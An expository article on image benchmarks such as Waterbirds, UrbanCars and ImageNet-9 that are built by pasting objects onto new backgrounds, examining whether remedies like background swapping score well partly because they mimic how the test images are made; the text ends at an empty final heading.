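# Circularity in spurious-correlation benchmarks built by image pasting

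## How Waterbirds and similar benchmarks are made

Waterbirds is a set of bird images that machine-learning researchers use to test whether an image classifier recognises the object or relies on the background. Most photographs of gulls and pelicans show water, while most photographs of sparrows do not. A neural network trained on such photographs to separate waterbirds from landbirds can classify nearly all of them correctly just by detecting water. It then misclassifies birds on unusual backgrounds, such as a gull in a forest. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the dataset to provoke and measure this mistake in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

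*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes Waterbirds as the most widely used dataset for research on spurious correlations. Each image combines a bird from one photograph with a background from another, and several other benchmarks are made the same way. Many of the remedies that researchers test on these benchmarks also create training images by pasting objects cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. A high score may therefore be partly due to the similarity between the remedy and the benchmark, but it is hard to judge how much without knowing how the images are made.

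### Groups, standard training and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label and a feature that does not define it. The link may fail later. Water in the background is one such feature for waterbirds, since a pelican is a waterbird because of its species, even in a car park.

To test whether a classifier relies on the background, researchers sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and background. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) writes the set of groups as G = L × A, where L is the set of class labels and A is the set of spurious attributes. Most training images follow the correlation, showing waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The rest break it, showing waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A network could learn from these rarer images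 that the background does not determine the label.

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the classifier *f* with the lowest average error on the N training images:

minimise (1/N) · Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. Nothing in the sum refers to groups, so a group with 1% of the images carries about 1% of the weight, and a classifier can fail on it with little effect on the sum. Sagawa and colleagues studied a different objective, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which takes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages. Other researchers had proposed it earlier, and the new question was how it behaves in networks large enough to fit every training image perfectly. The corresponding metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group.

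### From two photographs to one image

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues first grouped the 200 species into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and the birds they list as waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird.

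The scenes come from Places, a database of ten million images sorted by type of scene. Sagawa and colleagues used four of its categories: *ocean* and *natural lake* for the water backgrounds, and *bamboo forest* and *broadleaf forest* for the land backgrounds. The land backgrounds therefore include no meadows, deserts or streets.

Next comes the pasting. Write *m* for the mask, with value 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, *x* for the bird photograph and *b* for the new scene at the same size. The composite is then

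m · x + (1 − m) · b

which keeps the pixels of *x* where the mask marks bird and takes the pixels of *b* everywhere else. This happens to all the birds. A cormorant that the photographer caught on a lake loses its lake and gets another one from Places, so the images that follow the correlation are composites just as much as those that break it.

Which scene a bird gets depends on a fixed rule. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds go onto water and 5% onto land, while 95% of the landbirds go onto land and 5% onto water. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the resulting counts:

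| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Of the 3,682 landbirds in the training set, 3,498 (95.0%) are on land, and of the 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 (95.0%) are on water. A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly.

Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. For a waterbird on land, both this imbalance and the background push a classifier towards the wrong answer, whereas for a landbird on water the imbalance favours the right one. This is probably part of why waterbirds on land are so often the worst group, and it means that a low score on that group does not measure reliance on backgrounds alone.

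Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs and moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. That works out to about 1,200 validation images and 5,800 test images. In both sets, half the landbirds and half the waterbirds appear on land and the rest on water, instead of following the 95% rule. The ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays as it is in CUB, so the four groups are not all the same size. Sagawa and colleagues split the backgrounds evenly because the 95% rule would have left only about 65 waterbirds on land in the test set, too few for a stable estimate. The even split leaves more than 600.

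Because the validation set is balanced, about 600 of its images break the correlation, compared with 240 in the training set. Anyone who tunes a method on it is therefore using more counterexamples than the method gets to train on. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings. They warned that a validation set normally comes from the same skewed data as the training set, which would make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

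The code that Sagawa and colleagues released includes the script that makes the Waterbirds images. The finished dataset is in a folder named waterbird_complete95_forest2water2, which roughly describes how it was made. Rerunning the script does not reproduce this dataset because the random choices differ, so a fair comparison needs the released copy. The script can be used to make variants with other backgrounds or group sizes.

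### Scoring a classifier

Take an invented classifier and 40 invented test images, ten from each group.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Waterbirds on water | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Worst-group accuracy is 40%, for waterbirds on land. Plain accuracy is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Papers on Waterbirds often calculate "average accuracy" differently. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set, to estimate how the classifier would do if the training set's correlation still held. With the weights 3,498, 184, 1,057 and 56, the same 40 predictions give an average of 95.9%.

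Real classifiers show the same spread. In slides on their paper, Sagawa and colleagues give the test errors of a network after standard training: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Weighting these errors by the training counts gives an average error just under 3%, which matches the paper's average accuracy of 97.3%. The worst-group accuracy is 60.0%. Without the weights, the same network would be right on about 87% of the balanced test images. Roder and Schweighofer state that they report unweighted accuracy, since the training weights make little sense once some groups are missing from training. Average accuracies from two papers may therefore differ by ten points even when the classifiers perform identically.

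Worst-group accuracy is also unstable. The network in the slides classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 did not carry over well to new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a single pass through the data, its worst-group test accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights it was 21.3%, and after a wider search over settings it was 63.7%. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from standard training, and the table in Chakraborty and colleagues has 76.8%. Each of these figures is used as a baseline for measuring gains, so a remedy that reaches 85% improves on standard training by eight points or by nearly eighty, depending on the baseline.

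### Why the authors pasted

The main attraction of building Waterbirds by pasting was control over the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues worked on three datasets, and they note that Waterbirds was the only one in which they could set the strength of the correlation and add images to the rare groups for testing. In CelebA, one of the other two, the images are celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, and nobody can generate more of them. To enlarge a rare group in Waterbirds, the researchers only had to paste more waterbirds onto forest backgrounds.

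Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, and pasting also provides these labels without manual annotation. With ordinary photographs, someone has to decide whether each background is land or water, and many pictures, such as one of a heron on a muddy bank, have no clear answer. In a composite, the background label comes from the Places category of the scene.

Compositing was also more practical than photographing several hundred seabirds in bamboo forests. CUB already had the masks and Places already had the scene labels, so a script could do the rest. Composites were a sensible choice for Sagawa and colleagues, who were asking how an optimisation method behaves when one group is very small. They needed a dataset with a known correlation and known groups, and it mattered little whether the pictures looked natural. Realism matters more in the later use of Waterbirds as a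 general test of robustness to backgrounds.

### Training sets without counterexamples

The 240 images that break the correlation make up 5% of the training set, and many remedies depend on them. Group DRO gives them more weight when the network does badly on them, and other methods resample them or retrain part of the network on a balanced subset. A harder version of the benchmark, the 100% correlation setting, removes them, leaving only the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water for training. Roder and Schweighofer use this setting alongside the usual one.

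When every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, the training data do not determine whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or the water. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *MaskTune* that if cows appear only on grass, the data do not show whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass. Reweighting cannot help, because there are no images in the missing groups to give more weight to.

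In Roder and Schweighofer's runs, removing those 240 images cut the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 74.9% to 33.4%, and plain accuracy from 93.6% to 68.4%. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% and 50% on the same test, so the networks were still using the bird to some extent, even though training didn't require it.

A remedy for this setting has to get the missing information from somewhere else, and background swapping does so by creating the counterexamples. It is a form of data augmentation, which alters training images to get more varied ones. Here, the same object appears on different backgrounds and keeps its label. In Roder and Schweighofer's version, a small network predicts a mask for each training image that separates the bird from its surroundings. An image generator then fills the bird-shaped hole, which gives a complete scene without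 the bird. During training, the program pastes a random bird onto a random scene from either kind of background and trains on the result with the bird's label. The classifier then sees albatrosses in forests about as often as on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. The method assumes that the label depends only on what lies inside the mask, which is true of Waterbirds by construction.

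### Wrong labels

Some landbirds in Waterbirds are labeled "waterbird". Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues traced the error to similarities between species names and released a corrected dataset. The mislabeling probably came from a program that searched species names for "tern", a seabird, and also matched "Eastern" and "Western". *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which builds a similar test on CUB, lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, though all three are landbirds.

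If these three are the affected species, the damage is modest but not negligible. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three would account for about 70 of the 1,113 training waterbirds, or 6%. Their share of the test waterbirds should be similar, and half of those test images are in the group that usually determines the score, waterbirds on land. A classifier that correctly identifies a pewee in a forest as a landbird is marked wrong. But it may instead call the pewee a waterbird, since pewees are also mislabeled in training and a network can memorize the exception. The net effect on any one method is hard to predict, which is a reason for caution about small differences between methods. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and simple reweighting reached 88.0%, a gap about half the size of the estimated share of wrong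 labels.

The error has also proved durable. The table by Wang and colleagues dates from October 2026, four years after the correction.

### UrbanCars and Citybirds

Li and colleagues made a different objection, that Waterbirds contains one spurious feature while real photographs contain many. Their benchmark, UrbanCars, has two. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car from the Stanford Cars dataset in the middle of a scene from Places, with a second object to its right. The scene is either in the city (an alley or crosswalk) or in the country (a forest road or field road). The second object comes from LVIS, a dataset of outlined objects, and is either a farm animal or something urban, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign.

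Both features agree with the label 95% of the time, following Waterbirds, and they do so independently of each other. That fixes the make-up of the training set:

- In 90.25% of the images (0.95 × 0.95), the scene and the second object both match the car.
- In 4.75%, only the scene is unusual, and in another 4.75% only the second object is.
- In 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), both are unusual.

With 4,000 training images per class, that last share is ten pictures of urban cars beside livestock on country roads, and ten of the reverse. The two classes are the same size, which removes the imbalance that complicates Waterbirds. The validation and test sets have neither correlation.

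UrbanCars has three binary labels, which make eight groups. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the groups in which both the background and the second object are unusual, so it reveals little about the effect of each feature alone. Li and colleagues therefore report how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. Under standard training, the drops are 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also use two simpler variants of UrbanCars, one with only the background as the spurious feature and one with only the second object.

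The pasting is, if anything, more visible in UrbanCars than in Waterbirds. A segmentation network predicted the car masks. The program scales each car's bounding square to half the width of the image and the second object's to a quarter, regardless of the road's perspective, so a cow and a fire hydrant come out the same size.

Citybirds, another bird benchmark, is also made by pasting images. So is ImageNet-9, which recombines objects and backgrounds from ImageNet photographs.

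## The argument that the test rewards its own construction

Background swapping creates training images by nearly the same procedure that produced the Waterbirds test images. In both cases, a program pastes a cut-out bird onto a scene chosen without regard to the bird's class. A classifier trained with swapping should therefore score well on the test, as most classifiers do on images like the ones they were trained on.

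The formula, the group counts and the sampling rules below come from Sagawa and colleagues and from Roder and Schweighofer. The claim about what a high score means is inferred from these, as is every calculation without a named source.

### How swapping recreates the test distribution

With *f* for the bird photograph, the compositing formula is x = m · f + (1 − m) · b. Write *y* for the label and *a* for the type of scene, land or water. Making a Waterbirds image amounts to four choices, and the probability of the image is the product of their probabilities:

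P(y) · P(f, m | y) · P(a | y) · P(b | a)

From left to right, these are the class, the bird within that class, the type of scene given the class, and the particular scene within that type.

The training and test sets differ in P(a | y), which follows the 95% rule in training and is even in the test. The other factors are about the same, since both sets draw on the same two collections. Background swapping also changes only P(a | y). It chooses the type of scene without regard to class, and if land and water are equally likely, the swapped training images have nearly the same distribution as the test images. Standard training minimises average error on the training distribution, so it works best when the two distributions match. The classifier needs no special ability to handle a shift between training and test, because swapping has already removed most of it.

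The Waterbirds counts show the size of the effect. Roder and Schweighofer's algorithm picks every training bird with equal probability, so the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds does not change. The last two columns give the expected counts for 4,795 draws under two of the rules they tried for choosing a scene.

| Group | Original training set | Land and water equally likely | Every training scene equally likely |
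|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,841 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 1,841 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | about 556 | 825 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 556 | 288 |

When both backgrounds are equally likely, half of each class appears on each one, as in the test set. Swapping has to move 45% of the training images into another group to reach this split.

Reweighting can produce the same proportions without pasting anything. Each waterbird on land would count about ten times and each landbird on land about half. But there would still be only 56 waterbirds on land, few enough for a large network to memorise. Swapping can put any of the 1,113 waterbirds on any of the 3,554 land scenes in the training set, which allows nearly four million combinations. These are worth much less than four million independent examples because the birds repeat, but they offer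 far more variety than 56 images. Group DRO and other reweighting methods also benefit from shared construction, because their counterexamples come from the same script as the test, but they have fewer counterexamples than swapping provides.

Roder and Schweighofer's results fit this account. With land and water equally likely, their worst-group accuracy was 93.8% on the full training set and 92.2% after they removed all 240 counterexamples. This small difference makes sense if swapping produces about the same distribution from either training set. When they drew from all training scenes with equal probability, about 74% of the scenes were land, but worst-group accuracy fell only to 93.1% and 91.7%. These drops are about as large as the variation between runs. Removing the correlation between background and label seems to matter more than matching the test's proportions.

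The match is also inexact in other ways. Roder and Schweighofer's masks come from a network that labels coarse patches, so the outlines are rougher than those in the test. Their scenes have a filled-in hole where another bird used to be. Roder and Schweighofer also resize, shift and rotate the birds before pasting them.

### A precedent from image corruptions

A similar problem arises with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that anyone who knows the test corruptions can apply them to the training images and "trivially adapt" to the test. Work on such benchmarks therefore leaves the test corruptions out of training. Background swapping on Waterbirds, by contrast, applies the test's own transformation to the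 training set.

Leaving the exact corruption out of training was not enough to keep the test independent of it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with several kinds of augmentation, none including motion blur, and tested them on blurred images. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did no better. This is probably because the geometric schemes overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks a lot like blur.

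To measure resemblance systematically, they then built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic transformations. For each scheme, they used the internal features of a trained network to calculate how close its most similar output came to a given corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the test error was above 0.6. When they mixed impulse noise into the training data, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. On new corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones, the augmentation schemes designed for robustness did much worse, although some still beat the baseline.

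If background swapping works the same way, it doesn't have to copy Waterbirds exactly to benefit from resembling it, and part of its gain may carry over to a different test. The parallel is limited, though. Nobody wants a classifier that copes only with motion blur, so training on the test's blur defeats the purpose, but researchers do want a classifier on Waterbirds to ignore the background.

### Why this is not leakage of test images

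Data leakage occurs when information that should be available only at test time gets into training, for example when the training set contains copies of test images. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed papers that report such errors and counted 329 affected studies in 17 fields. They focused on scientific claims that rest on a model's performance and excluded research on new machine-learning methods, which includes background swapping.

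When test images leak into the training data, the score overstates how well the classifier would do on new images of the same kind, and removing the copies corrects it. When the training and test images are instead built the same way, there may be no copies to remove. For example, Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, filter out every bird that appears in the Waterbirds validation or test set, but the remaining data still consists of CUB birds pasted onto Places scenes. The resulting score can be a good estimate of performance on new composites, but it is misleading when read as an estimate for photographs.

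Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy defines leakage more broadly than everyday usage does, and includes test sets that are not drawn from the distribution of scientific interest. That category fits the circularity argument more closely. It would arguably cover a Waterbirds score used as evidence about birds in the wild, but not the same score used as evidence about composite images.

### Four things a method can share with the test

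A method can resemble a pasted test in its pasting artefacts, its clean split between object and background, its image sources, and its assumption that the background doesn't predict the label. Some of what a classifier learns from these features should carry over to photographs much better than the rest.

Pasting artefacts are the easiest to see. A pasted bird may have a hard outline, a rim of pixels from its old surroundings, or light from the wrong side. Such traces can help a classifier, because a network that detects outlines can locate the bird and focus on the region inside. Detecting pasted outlines should be useless on unedited photographs, which have none. *DeePaste* (2021), which presents a cleaner way of pasting objects to make training data, reports that naive pasting leaves artefacts that cause models to do poorly on real images.

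The bird and the scene separate cleanly in a composite because replacing the scene leaves every pixel of the bird unchanged. In a photograph, the bird and the scene affect each other: leaves tint the plumage green, reeds cross the body, and the waterline hides the legs. In terms of the formula, *f* depends on *b* even within a class. Composites contain no examples of a bird's appearance changing with its surroundings, so the robustness to backgrounds that a classifier learns from them should carry over only partly to photographs. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge similar limits in their method, which does not check whether the object and the scene fit together and may place objects unrealistically.

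A recent method depends on the split even more heavily. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, leave a trained classifier as it is and add a small module that rewrites the classifier's internal representation of the background. Training the module requires pairs of images with the same bird on different backgrounds, which they make for Waterbirds and UrbanCars with the benchmarks' "native compositing pipelines". Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 93.8%, against 75.8% for standard training. At test time the module also needs a mask of the background, which Wang and Lu take from the bird masks supplied with the data, so the method receives the line along which the script pasted the bird. Using it on an ordinary photograph would require producing a mask first, and it may not be possible to make a clean one for a heron among reeds.

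Waterbirds uses only four kinds of scene, and a classifier that has learned to disregard them may still react to snow or a car park. This would probably cause little trouble with photographs of large, well-lit birds in woods and on lakes, but it might cause a lot with photographs of distant birds on rubbish tips. A classifier given standard training on Waterbirds has seen the same narrow range of scenes, so both classifiers may score lower without the gap between them changing.

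The assumption that the background carries no information is true in the test but false in most places where people watch birds. In a hypothetical set of distant silhouettes over the open sea, 95% of the birds are waterbirds, but their shapes don't show which class they belong to. A classifier that uses the sea is right 95% of the time, while one that ignores it, and has learned that the two classes are equally common overall, is right about half the time. Gao and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of informative backgrounds for cases like this, with camera-trap photographs as an example. The assumption still works if the only goal is to classify birds well in unusual places, but it fails if the goal also includes the many birds in their usual ones.

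Some remedies share only some of these features. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025) separates the object from the rest of the image and uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to combine the object with elements from other classes. It relies on the same split and much the same assumption about the label, but its images need not have the hard edges of plain pasting. A high Waterbirds score for such a method would therefore be harder to attribute to artefacts.

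### Which images the baseline has seen

Both the baseline and the remedy affect whether familiarity with pasted images can explain a gain. The table compares standard training with background swapping for four combinations of training and test images.

| Original training images | Images that swapping adds | Test images | Example | Can familiarity with pasting explain a gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
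| Pasted | Pasted | Pasted | Waterbirds, UrbanCars | Not by itself, since both classifiers have it |
| Photographs | Pasted | Pasted | Training on ImageNet, testing on ImageNet-9 | Yes, since only swapping provides it |
| Photographs | Pasted | Photographs | Training and testing on unedited wildlife pictures | No, and it may do harm |
| Pasted | Pasted | Photographs | Training on Waterbirds, testing on wild birds | No, since the test has no pasting |

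Waterbirds belongs in the first row, which weakens the simplest version of the circularity argument. Its original training images are all composites, so standard training exposes a network to pasted outlines as much as training with swapping does. If the network trained with swapping scores higher, the reason cannot just be that the other network was unfamiliar with pasted images.

Even if both networks have the same chance to use the outlines, the one trained with swapped backgrounds may gain more from doing so. In the original training set, the background predicts the label 95% of the time, so a network gains little by locating the bird precisely. Swapping makes the background useless for predicting the label, so the network has to find the bird, and a pasted edge helps it do that. Swapping could therefore increase a network's reliance on artefacts that were already in its training data.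 This is a conjecture, and comparing Waterbirds scores alone cannot test it.

In the second row the problem is more direct. ImageNet-9 includes a set called Mixed-Rand, in which, as Wang and Lu describe it, each object appears on a background drawn independently of its class. For a network trained only on photographs, both the unexpected background and the look of a pasted image are new. Training on pasted images could reduce the errors caused by either. A gain on Mixed-Rand might therefore mean that the network relies less on backgrounds, or only that pasting itself causes fewer errors.

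### The reply from controlled experiment

Defenders of pasted tests can answer that the training and test images match by design, because a controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. The researcher keeps the bird, changes the scene, and sees whether the prediction changes. Unedited photographs do not allow this, because a gull in a forest also differs from a gull at sea in pose, lighting and distance from the camera. A poor score on such photographs could come from any of these differences, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the background.

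On this view, training on random backgrounds is also legitimate, because it is a direct way to teach a classifier to ignore them. Testing on random backgrounds then shows whether the classifier does so. Schools likewise teach long division and then test it, and the exam is informative as long as the problems are new. The birds in the Waterbirds test set are new, so a classifier that labels them correctly on any background has learned what the researchers wanted it to learn.

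This reply is correct about composites. If a classifier identifies new birds equally well on land and on water, its predictions on composites depend little on which of these two backgrounds the image has. That is a real achievement, given how badly standard training does.

The experiment does not show how the classifier ignores the background. One network might have learned the shapes of bills and feet, while another might look for the pasted outline and judge only the colours and textures inside it. Both ignore the background in the sense that the test measures, and they could get the same score, but only the first would be likely to keep its advantage in unedited photographs. The experiment cannot distinguish them because every image in it is a composite. Using only composites rules out pasting as an explanation for differences between groups, but it also makes it impossible to see what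 would happen without pasting.

### How one gain fits several outcomes

An invented example makes the gap concrete. Suppose that standard training gets 60 of 100 pasted waterbirds on land right, and that background swapping raises this to 90. Suppose also that standard training gets 60 of 100 unedited photographs of waterbirds on land right. Let *s* be the share of the 30-point gain that comes from features which photographs also have, such as bills and feet. The rest comes from features that exist only in composites. If swapping does no other harm, accuracy on the photographs is

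60 + 30 · s

| Source of the gain | Pasted test | Photographs | Gain on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bird's own features (s = 1) | 90% | 90% | 30 points |
| Half and half (s = 0.5) | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Only the pasted outline (s = 0) | 90% | 60% | none |

The score on the pasted test is the same in every row. Adding more pasted images would make the 90% more precise but would give no information about *s*.

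Average accuracy can even fall when the whole gain carries over. Suppose 95% of photographed waterbirds are on water, and a classifier with standard training gets 95% of those right, partly thanks to the water, but only 60% of those on land. Its overall accuracy on waterbirds is then 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 93%. If swapping backgrounds removes the help from the water, and the classifier then gets 90% right on both backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points and overall accuracy falls by about three. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the mistakes on unusual backgrounds are.

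These numbers only show what is possible. Estimating *s* requires either a test on photographs or an experiment that varies the pasting and the background separately.

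## Experiments that separate pasting from a change of background

A classifier that does badly on a pasted image may be reacting to the new background or to the traces of pasting. To find out which, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. Researchers have tried this with both test and training images, mostly using ImageNet photographs and kitchen products instead of birds.

### Pasting onto a background of the same class

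The best-known control of this kind is part of ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Noise or Signal*. The dataset sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images in each. ImageNet supplies a rectangle around each object, and the segmentation algorithm GrabCut traces the object's outline inside it. To get a background without its object, Xiao and colleagues covered the rectangle with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the same photograph. They avoided neural networks that fill holes, because one might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

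Three of the test sets are enough to separate the two effects:

- *Original* contains the unedited photographs.
- *Mixed-Same* puts each object on a background from its own class, such as a dog on another dog's lawn.
- *Mixed-Rand* puts each object on a background from a random class, such as a dog on a reef.

Images in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand have rough outlines and slivers of old background around the object, so these flaws should not be the reason for a drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand.

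The table gives the accuracy of two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. One was trained on all the ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop to Mixed-Same | Further drop to Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |

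Both networks lose about 20 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, so they would appear equally dependent on backgrounds without the control. The control shows that the class of the background accounts for 30% of the drop in the first network and 69% in the second.

The other networks in the study show the same split. The step from Original to Mixed-Same makes up 57% to 70% of the total drop in the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 31% to 34% in the five trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason but did not find it. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap between the mixed sets by only 2.3 points, and training on more images made no noticeable difference.

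These networks are old, but a recent replication gives similar figures. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for training image encoders on captioned pictures, fits a simple classifier to the features of three encoders and tests it on ImageNet-9. Accuracy falls by 6.0 to 7.0 points from Original to Mixed-Same, and by another 11.1 to 12.1 points from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. The first drop is 35% to 39% of the total, close to the share in the older nine-class networks.

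Many papers report only the gap between the two mixed sets. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a gap of 2.4 points for the best model. Networks with advanced pre-training such as DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, have a larger gap than ordinary ImageNet networks. Some networks trained to reduce bias have a slightly smaller gap but much lower accuracy on the individual sets, so a small gap alone does not show that a classifier is good.

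The step from Original to Mixed-Same doesn't isolate the effect of pasting either, because it can also change the scene. A fish in an angler's hands may be pasted onto a reef, a typical fish background but a very different scene.

In Waterbirds, the images of waterbirds on water and on land roughly correspond to the two mixed sets. The dataset has no equivalent of Original, so it can't be used to measure how much pasting lowers accuracy across all four groups.

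### Edges that suit one background better than another

The control assumes that pasting does equal damage on both kinds of background, which is doubtful. An aeroplane cut from a photograph of the sky may keep a thin rim of blue, which is nearly invisible against another blue sky but obvious against brick. Backgrounds of the same class tend to resemble the one the object came from, so edges should be less conspicuous in Mixed-Same than in Mixed-Rand. Part of the gap between the two may therefore be due to edges. Xiao and colleagues removed test objects that kept a lot of their old background, but objects with thin rims could remain.

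In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut eight kinds of objects and eight kinds of background from photographs, and used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the pairing of objects with backgrounds that was hardest for them. Li then tested this pairing on another 20 classifiers, using new photographs, and compared it with random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds, so the amount of pasting was the same throughout.

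To check whether pasting itself affected the results, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and left out any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Fourteen of the 20 classifiers passed on the new photographs. Their average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, with most of the difference coming from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. The choice of background therefore matters even for classifiers that are little affected by pasting.

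The check is easier to pass than the test, however, because an object pasted back where it came from has almost no visible edge. Any leftover rim matches its surroundings. Six classifiers failed the check anyway, but one that passes may still fail when an object with a blue rim is pasted onto a brick wall. On the first set of photographs, scores for aeroplanes were 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds. Reliance on the sky would produce this pattern, and leftover sky around the aeroplane could add to it.

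Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, controlled statistically for the edges left by pasting. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet scenes and pasted in other objects, ranked by how much their class differed from that of the object removed. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar objects to the least similar. The decline remained in a regression that accounted for the object's size and placement and for differences between individual objects and scenes. It also remained in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, where the regression additionally accounted for abrupt changes at the object's boundary.

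This is the best evidence so far that conspicuous edges alone do not account for the effect of the background. However, the similarity measure comes from image classifiers, and distances based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave a different curve. Bersch and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate how closely an object and a scene are related from how well the two match visually. They do not count the drop from the original photographs as part of the decline, because scaling and inserting the object may have caused some of that drop.

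Wang and Lu take a simpler precaution and discard image pairs with conspicuous editing artefacts, which presumably leaves the faint ones in.

### What a network learns from pasted training images

All these comparisons use classifiers that learned from ordinary photographs. The circularity argument is about remedies that add pasted images to the training set, and here Xiao and colleagues have a less familiar result. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others. Three of the networks matter most:

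| Training images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 53.6% | 86.0% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 14.6% |

The network trained on Mixed-Same saw only pasted objects, but the background still indicated the class. If familiarity with pasting were enough to raise accuracy on pasted images, this network should beat the one trained on photographs. It was 0.6 points better on Mixed-Same and 2.2 points worse on Mixed-Rand, which are small differences for a test of 4,050 images. Training on Mixed-Rand raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 18 points. Familiarity with pasting therefore explains little of this gain on its own, even though that explanation had seemed most likely for a network trained only on photographs.

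The network trained on Mixed-Rand, whose backgrounds are random, apparently didn't need pasted edges to recognise most objects. It got 73.2% of unedited photographs right, slightly more than it got on pasted images. The backgrounds can't have helped it much, since it scored 14.6% on backgrounds alone and guessing would give 11.1%. However, unedited photographs also show objects whole, without segmentation errors, and this advantage may have hidden some loss from the missing edges.

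Training on pasted images instead of photographs lowered accuracy on the photographs in Original by about 11 points for Mixed-Same and about 13 points for Mixed-Rand. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the class of the background was not randomised. Poor outlines are one likely cause, because Xiao and colleagues removed the worst ones by hand only from the test set. A remedy that mixes pasted images with photographs might avoid much of this drop.

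### Detectors that learn the edge

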